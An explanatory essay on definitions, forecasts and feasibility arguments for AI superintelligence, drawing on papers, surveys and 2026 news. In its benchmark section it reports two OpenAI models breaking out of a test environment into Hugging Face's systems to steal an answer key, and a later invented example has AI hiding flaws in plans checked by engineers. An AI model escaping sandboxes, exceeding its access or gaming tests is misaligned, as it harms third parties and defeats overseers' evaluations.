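# How to judge how near superintelligence is, and what limits the judgement

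## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The AI systems of late 2026 already outdo people in some of those domains, most notably mathematics. The people who build, study and forecast these systems disagree about how long the other domains will take. Some say a year or so, others say decades, and a few prominent executives say superintelligence has already arrived.

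In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, posted the same claim that week, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. "Singularity" is an old term, roughly for the point at which machines drive technological progress faster than people can follow or predict. Other executives had come close to the claim earlier in the year. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in March Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said human-level AI had effectively arrived, and that in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

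The dispute flared again in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model, Claude. Musk said that superintelligence was here but, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out, did not say which model had reached it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he wrote, in a post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces.

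People who think superintelligence is still to come disagree just as much about when it will arrive. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit held by NDTV in October that it could be a year to 18 months away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a range of one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The same article quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who expects AI to need years, if not decades, just to match the full range of human skills. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* also gives an estimate of decades from sceptical scientists, including Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge, who thinks even human-level AI is "a long, long way off".

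Part of the disagreement is over what "singularity" means. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes it to mean AI that surpasses humans, and Live Science defines it as a point past which people can neither predict nor control technology. An AI system could meet any one of these definitions without meeting the other two. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was asked whether the singularity had arrived and replied "No, and nor does Altman". Altman's own forecast supports Russell's reply. He had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which fits poorly with the claim that the singularity is already under way.

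### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

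Good also forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The paper describes a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. That description is remarkably close to the AI of 2026, but the forecast was too early by at least a quarter of a century.

The present meaning of "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with people. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which achieve what no single person can but are not intellects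 (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example). The wording at the head of this section, which includes "virtually all domains of interest", is Bostrom's later version.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly at human level across most cognitive work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Both terms refer to ability across a broad range of tasks, so a system can be extremely good at one task without being either. A chess program that beats every living player is still useless at everything else. Turner calls present systems "spiky" because, in Turner's view, they are already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways, but their common sense still falls short.

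How long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence is a separate question. Good guessed that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. Bostrom also expected the transition to be short, for several reasons. Each doubling of chip speed would let the same AI think twice as fast, even without new ideas. Skills learned by one AI could be copied to another, whereas each human has to learn them from scratch. AIs would also help to build better AIs.

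### How laboratories make and test a model

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Each model is a neural network, in practice a very large collection of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

Training starts with pretraining. The network processes a vast body of text in small pieces called tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and at every point it gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss at that point is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident wrong predictions produce a large loss. The training program then adjusts all the network's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats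 this across trillions of tokens. The network's pretraining loss is its average loss on text it has not seen before. To keep lowering it, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, and a grader scores each attempt. Training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. This procedure doesn't limit the model to what people have already written. The purest example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that it used no human games, played itself millions of times, and within days could beat earlier versions that had defeated the world's best players. The method works best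 where a machine can easily do the grading, as it can with a move in Go, a piece of code or a formal proof, and is harder to apply to a business strategy.

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions across many subjects. ARC-AGI uses unfamiliar kinds of visual puzzles to test whether a model can teach itself a new skill on the spot. In late July 2026, according to Live Science, the best model scored 30.2% on the newest version, where people generally score close to 100%. A benchmark score is evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, and any conclusion about other work requires a further inference. Sometimes the score itself is misleading. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability broke out of their closed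 environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answer key.

### Recursive self-improvement

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human work. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how long each generation takes to build the next. If the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on, the endless series fits into 24 months, and something like Good's explosion follows. But if improvements get harder to find, so that every generation takes 12 months even though its builders are more capable, the same loop produces steady progress and no explosion. The numbers in both cases are invented, and the concept of self-improvement is compatible with either.

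Self-improvement also comes in degrees. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but not yet self-improving AI. Ten months later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) still listed choosing research goals, validating results and overseeing the computing infrastructure as jobs for humans. In a June 2025 essay, Altman described a "larval version" of the process.

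People can agree on the test and still disagree on the result. TechCentral put the question to two South African experts, the technology investor Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, and both used recursive self-improvement as the test. Unlike Rosman, Sidley thinks it has begun, because he says Claude will do most of the work on its next version.

People in the field call the start of this process "takeoff", and argue over whether it will be fast or slow. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word "singularity", described an unmistakable break. Altman expects a gradual change that starts while daily life still looks normal. If Altman is right, there may be no particular day when it happens, which makes it harder to say how near it is. Bostrom, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares the change to falling into a black hole, where a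 person crossing the edge notices nothing.

### How to state a forecast

"Superintelligence by 2030" is hard to assess as a forecast, because it gives no hint of how sure the speaker is. The usual remedy is a probability distribution over dates, which people in the field call a timeline. Take an invented forecaster whose view of some AI milestone looks like this:

| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
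|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% |

The median is 2034, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2060, leaving a 10% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The median is much closer to the start of the interval than to the end, which is common because the milestone could be delayed for decades but can't arrive before the forecast is made.

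A second forecaster might have the same median of 2034 but an 80% interval from 2032 to 2037. A headline that reported only the median would be the same for both. But the first forecaster gives a one-in-ten chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, while the second gives that almost no chance, and this difference may matter most to anyone who has to prepare.

Real forecasts often supply only a point or two of such a curve. Bostrom's paper set out "the case for" superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, and many readers took this for a prediction. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the actual probability, all things considered, at under 50% by 2033, which places the median after that year. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, a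 figure that Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The median falls after 2027 if the probability is 35%, but within about 13 months of the forecast if it is 65%. Turner's "could be" a year to 18 months away has no probability attached, so we can't tell whether it conflicts with either forecast.

Forecasters need to define the milestone as carefully as the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a survey of one month's forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz titles one part "Time Until What?" because people who seem to contradict each other are often forecasting different events. West's "years, if not decades" referred to matching human skills, while the AI Futures Project's one to ten years referred to superintelligence, which is a higher bar. Their forecasts are therefore further apart than the numbers suggest.

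### Three questions that run together

Whether superintelligence is possible, whether present methods lead to it, and how soon it will come are separate questions, and answering one leaves the others largely open.

LeCun thinks machine superintelligence is possible, and AMI, a company founded on that belief, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. But he calls large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", according to *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*. His reason is partly arithmetic, set out in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about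 two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to about 100 terabytes. LeCun infers that text alone will never produce human-level AI. This claim about one method doesn't imply a date for superintelligence, since a better method might be found next year or in thirty years.

The same goes for a March 2025 survey on methods of reaching AGI, which *Frankenstein has left the laboratory* cites. In it, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

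Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project agree that AI is speeding up AI research, but they disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project treats superhuman AI researchers as one milestone and AI that surpasses humans in all areas as the next, reached by the same process. Tadepalli replies that this last step may depend on things that faster AI research does not supply, such as data from other kinds of work, so evidence of faster research is a poor guide to when superintelligence will come.

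Three obstacles make it hard to judge how soon superintelligence will arrive. First, it has no agreed threshold, so Musk and LeCun can look at the same proof of the Riemann hypothesis and disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. Second, the most advanced research is done in private. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four researchers inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded in November 2026 that development there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Third, each observer sees only part of the field. Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in the rate of progress.

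## Deciding what will count as superintelligence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, said the executives who announced the singularity in 2026 could be ignored because none of them had defined it. "Superintelligence" does have definitions, but they differ in whom the AI must beat, at how many tasks and by how much. A forecast that is right for one definition may be wrong by decades for another. The simplest way to compare the definitions is to work out what evidence would show that an AI system met each one.

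### Better than each person, or than everyone together

More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition. A sceptic can dispute that a system meets it by naming a task that people still do better, as LeCun did with driving. A defender might reply that driving is partly a physical skill, or that "essentially all" allows an exception or two. Proving that a system meets the definition is much harder, because it would require comparing the system with the best person alive at every cognitive task, and nobody has a list of those tasks.

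Bostrom has also used a looser definition. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described AI that greatly surpasses every human "in most professions", a much lower bar than virtually all domains. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert objected to the term "typical human" because they could not say what one was. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should also have explained "most professions", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

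Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that AIs that are collectively smarter than all eight billion people combined "would certainly count" as superintelligence. He meant this as a clear example, so weaker systems might also count. Nobody could run the comparison, because humanity has never worked on one problem as a single team.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a more definite version. It defines superintelligence as an AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence of their own and give it the problem. The AI has to outperform them at virtually every kind of task, though it may consist of millions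 of copies working together.

A trial on this scale would need hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour, but historical cases can serve as rough substitutes. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so the proof that Alpöge worked out with Claude is some evidence that AI can beat a large group of experts on one problem. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Alpöge took part in the work and famous successes get far more attention than AI's failures.

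An AI that outperformed every individual at everything, but not a large research organisation, would be superintelligent by the Future of Life Institute's definition but not by that of Genewein and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues also considered a different test, under which an AI is superintelligent once it does as well alone as it does with a large group of people. That test is attractive because researchers could run it one field at a time, by giving the same problems to the AI with and without human partners. They rejected it as the main definition, partly because it is probably stricter and partly because readers might conclude that people no longer matter. Even if people could not help the AI solve problems, someone would still have to decide which results are worth having.

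### One score for every task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two co-authors of the DeepMind paper, had proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in 2007. It applies to any agent, meaning any system that acts and receives rewards. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments carry more weight. If an environment takes 3 bits to describe, perfect performance in it adds 1/8 to the score. If it takes 10 bits, perfect performance adds only 1/1,024.

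Nobody can calculate this score for a real AI system, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program that produces one. The score also sets no threshold for human level or superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use it to justify leaving those thresholds rough. They argue that if intelligence lies on a continuous scale, it is enough that superintelligence is far above human level. They allow that one could restrict the sum to tasks people care about, but then somebody has to choose the tasks, which was the difficulty with "virtually all domains of interest".

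### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes grades instead of a single threshold. An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

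Each system gets a grade for either narrow or general ability. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) has a version of the grid that rates the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as superhuman in the narrow column. The top of the general column is artificial superintelligence, which no system had reached. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places the leading language models of about 2024 at only Emerging on this scheme.

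The labels "narrow" and "general" are too crude to describe a system that does 60% of human tasks well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this objection and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a test an examiner could carry out. It divides human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. The examiner gives the AI several tasks for each faculty, keeping them secret so that the AI cannot have seen the answers in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, and an independent party checks the results. The resulting profile might put a system at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th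 for learning.

This is a good way to test for AGI, but it stops being informative at about the point where superintelligence starts. A system that slightly outperforms everyone in the sample gets the same top ranking as one that vastly outperforms them. The sample is also unlikely to contain a world-class mathematician or negotiator. Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

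### Milestones in AI research, and effects on the world

Forecasters who study recursive self-improvement often use milestones based on work inside AI companies. One is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI.

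A company is unlikely to dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has an Automated Coder, but it could ask its managers, or have one team work for a month without AI and another without human programmers. Outsiders would depend on what the company chose to publish. Both milestones can also be met while people are still useful. The Automated Coder milestone only compares two losses, so a company could prefer to keep its coding AI and still suffer badly from losing its engineers.

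Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a broader milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. An AI can meet this definition by matching those professionals, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence has to greatly exceed them. One forecaster could therefore call such a system AGI and another could call it superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues place expert-level AI of this kind between the two.

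In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers to define the threshold mainly by its consequences, reasoning that people need to know how long they have before AI disrupts their plans. The essay describes "transformative AI" as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (had goals that people did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord's personal forecast later in the essay uses a stricter definition, AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress. An AI that doubled the rate of progress but could not take over would meet only the first definition.

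Other people use "transformative AI" to mean something much larger. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take that to mean economic growth ten times as fast.

Official statistics would show mass unemployment or a jump in growth, but perhaps years after the AI that caused it first existed. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. AI will probably spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet. Nobody would want to run an experiment to confirm that an AI could take over. Effects are also an unreliable sign of superintelligence. Huge numbers of AIs at ordinary expert level might double the rate of progress, while a superintelligence locked in a laboratory might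 change nothing outside it.

### How far the wording moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some respondents predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others predicted when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

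The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation, or nearly every one. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not an accident of one sample.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes the time the economy would take to adopt the machines. But both questions contained the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so adoption time can explain the gap only if respondents ignored the instruction. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, though they point out that the questions were asked in different contexts. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to do the same for four particular occupations, including surgeon, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking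 about the hardest case first may well have led them to give later dates.

Another result supports the earlier date. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. The median projection from those answers was 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations.

The form of the question affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For tasks, the first group's answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34. This difference is slightly larger than the ten to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for such effects. A forecaster's answer to only one form of the question is therefore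 a less reliable guide to their own opinion than they might think.

Sometimes two definitions share a name. Grace and colleagues call their task milestone "high-level machine intelligence", the same phrase Müller and Bostrom had used for a machine as good as a typical human at most professions. The RAND review at one point uses the older, much easier definition when reporting the newer survey's results. Anyone who read only that passage would think researchers expected only typical human performance by 2047.

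Two US bills define superintelligence differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposed law, counts any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any AI able to disempower humanity. People who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, so the wording of the definition could determine who is jailed. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had set a much higher bar in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their definition requires three abilities at once: to work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, to match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

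### When ability is uneven

These differences matter more because AI improves faster at some things than at others. The Week reports that Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the AI does not keep learning from experience. A single total score can hide such a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues assessed ten cognitive abilities and scored GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 57% of the way to AGI, but Sarma and colleagues note that systems at that stage still had critical deficits in long-term memory.

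Roughly speaking, the best models of 2026 help to prove famous conjectures and write excellent software, but do not retain what they learned last week and do badly at unfamiliar visual puzzles. Whether they count as superintelligent depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute: beats all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No, because learning on the job is too big an exception |
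| Genewein and colleagues: beats huge teams of experts at virtually all tasks | No, although it might on single problems in mathematics |
| Morris and colleagues: superhuman, narrow | Arguably yes, in mathematics |
| Morris and colleagues: superhuman, general | No |
| Grace and colleagues: unaided, better and cheaper at every task | No |
| Automated Coder | Possibly, since only software work counts |
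| Ord: transformative AI, in the version with "or" | Possibly, if its strengths alone doubled the rate of technological progress |
| Sanders and Casar: matches humans across a broad range of tasks | Arguably yes |

Some critics conclude from such unevenness that the question of how close AI is to superintelligence has no answer. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing. If AI is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, there is no single quantity to track, and no agreed way to combine its strengths and weaknesses into an overall measure.

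Sarma and colleagues give this objection some weight but think it has limits. If AGI means doing *all* tasks at human expert level, the definition makes sense however uneven the AI is. An examiner can compare the AI with human experts separately at programming, diagnosis, negotiation and every other task, and pass it when it fails none of them. The examiner never has to decide how many points of programming make up for a point of negotiation.

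This reply works for defining the end point, but it helps much less in judging how far away that point is. The review concedes that a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far away, depending on what is in the other 20%. Most definitions in use also have a weaker term than "all". Suppose AI reaches expert level in ten fields, one in each of these invented years: 2024, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2060. If "most" means six fields, AI meets that definition in 2029. If "virtually all" means nine, AI meets it in 2040, and it meets "all" in 2060. Forecasters could therefore agree on every fact and still give dates 31 years apart.

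Superintelligence is harder to define than expert-level AI because the AI has to exceed people *greatly*. In chess that could mean winning 99 games out of 100, and in engineering it could mean finishing in a tenth of the time, but we have no obvious way to tell whether those margins are equally large. The critics are therefore right that a general "distance to superintelligence" is poorly defined. A forecaster can still ask a meaningful question by naming the fields, the people AI must outperform and the margin, and asking when AI will meet those conditions.

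### Hikers in a cloud

Ord defends vague terms by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Before climbing, some hikers talk about how it will feel to be inside the cloud and then above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze, and cannot agree on whether they are in the cloud yet. The mist thickens, then thins, and eventually everyone agrees that they are above it. The terms "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" were useful on the ground, where they helped the hikers plan to bring ropes and cameras, but were not much use at the cloud's edges.

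The argument over whether AGI has already arrived partly fits this comparison. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current AI should count as AGI. Ord would set a slightly higher standard but accepts that the matter is debatable, much as hikers at the edge of a cloud might disagree about what to call the mist. The view of Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute fits less well. She told CBS News in September that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, whereas hikers at the edge of a cloud don't usually think it is still far away.

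The likely reason is that height on a mountain is a single measure. Ord's comparison covers disagreements about how much ability is enough, but people who argue about AGI also disagree about which abilities count. One person may be impressed mainly by hard proofs, while another looks mainly for common sense and learning on the job, so they are in effect measuring different things. The comparison works better for a single ability, such as chess. People once argued about whether computers really played better than grandmasters, and nobody does now.

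The hikers' reason for using ropes is a better guide to deciding what will count as superintelligence than the words they used. They roped themselves together because they would not be able to see far, and a rule such as "rope up when visibility falls below ten metres" works without a definition of a cloud.

### Choosing a threshold

Someone with a decision to make can write the same kind of rule for AI. They should first identify the change in AI that would make them decide differently, then describe a test for it precisely enough that a stranger could run it and reach the same verdict. The methods of Burnell and colleagues are useful here, especially secret tasks, an outside examiner and a comparison with people who do the same work under the same conditions. Finally, they should write down another reasonable threshold and see whether it leads to a different decision.

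In an invented case, AI drafts the plans for a country's electricity grid, and engineers at the regulator check every plan before it takes effect. The plans may one day be so far beyond the engineers' understanding that their approval means nothing. Building a replacement for the check would take four years, and the regulator has to decide in December 2026 whether to start.

The regulator cares about the point at which its engineers can no longer tell a safe plan from a dangerous one. This gives "greatly exceeds" a practical meaning and makes driving and the Riemann hypothesis irrelevant. For the test, an outside body prepares 400 pairs of plans and keeps them secret. A simulation too slow and costly for everyday use has confirmed that one plan in each pair is safe. The other is a copy in which an AI has hidden a serious flaw. The engineers spend a day on each pair, with their usual tools,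 and pick the plan they think is safe.

If the engineers were only guessing, they would pick correctly about 200 times, and luck would rarely move the total by more than 20. The regulator therefore decides that AI has crossed the threshold if they get fewer than 220 right. Engineers who could still find the safe plan 60% of the time would average 240 and would fall below 220 in only about one test in 50.

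The regulator's other, broader threshold applies the same test in ten fields where the government relies on expert advice, and requires the experts to fail in at least nine. This is much closer to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Suppose the regulator thinks AI has a 40% chance of crossing the grid threshold by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance of crossing the broad one. Suppose also that a replacement is worth starting now if the chance of needing it by then is above 20%. The regulator should then start building if it uses the grid threshold and wait if it uses the broad one. The grid threshold is the right one for this decision because the regulator's engineers check only grid plans. A forecast of a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2030 could therefore be accurate and still lead the regulator to start too late.

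## Judging whether superintelligence is feasible

Before estimating when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster should check that neither physics nor logic rules it out. It is fairly easy to judge whether superintelligence is possible in principle, but much harder to judge whether present methods lead to it.

### From the brain to something greater

The human brain shows that matter can be arranged to think at a human level. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to natural laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. This means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the result would be a human-level AI. Evolution also supports the feasibility of human-level AI, because it produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who have some, should be able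 to do it faster.

Several thinkers deny that a computer could do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objected that an emulation might have no real mind, but a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining objection is that something non-physical affects what people do and that nobody could recreate it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

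This takes the argument only as far as human level. Genewein and colleagues describe what digital computers could then add, and the whole argument runs as follows:

1. The brain is a physical machine, and it produces human-level intelligence.
2. People can build an artificial machine that does what the brain does.
3. If that machine runs on digital computers, people can speed it up, copy it together with everything it has learned, and let the copies share new knowledge.
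4. Enough fast, well-coordinated copies would greatly outperform people in virtually all cognitive domains.
5. Superintelligence is therefore possible.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute for ordinary computers. It would be doubtful if Penrose were right. Quantum mechanics forbids exact copying of an unknown quantum state, so a mind that depended on such states might be impossible to copy exactly.

Premise 4 covers the step from human level to far beyond it. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in under four days. Bostrom noted that a new AI can be copied from an existing one, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch as every human does. Coordination could improve too, because an AI chief executive could talk directly to 50,000 employees, whereas a human one has to work through layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions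 of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

But some tasks do not split into parts, and identical copies may all make the same mistake. A thousand average chess players voting on every move would probably still lose to the world champion. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of task a large group of AIs would do better than a single AI. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for work that human organisations already divide up, such as designing an aircraft, and weakest for work that depends on one exceptional insight.

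### The intelligence explosion

Good's idea was that an AI that could design better minds would not have to rely on sheer numbers. Chalmers restates the idea to make its assumptions explicit. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

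1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step allows for exceptions, because a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop it. The time limits are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

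The case for premise 2 is that engineers can usually improve whatever method produced their first success. This is true of most software, including learning algorithms, though not of every method. Parents, for example, produce human-level intelligence but can't produce geniuses by trying harder.

Premise 3 needs a stronger assumption, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, so the thesis has to hold for only a few dozen generations. But if the gains halve every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21% above the start. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) thinks something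 like this is likely, because most AI systems had improved quickly at first and then run into great difficulties.

Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he answers that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

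Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers this far too little support for such an extraordinary claim. Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so his example is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. Turing's machines also had no obvious ability to design anything, whereas the argument requires a designer that produces a better designer.

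Thorstad also gives reasons to expect returns to diminish. One is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold, and the industry made up the difference with enormous amounts of labour and money. Another is that bottlenecks limit the gains from speeding up part of a process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth alone, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. A third is that accelerating growth often stops. A 1960 model, for example, extrapolated the growth of world population to infinity by 2026.

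Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but doubt that this would slow AI systems doing research as much as it slows human researchers. An industry that needs eighteen times as many people has to spend years training them, but a company could start eighteen times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

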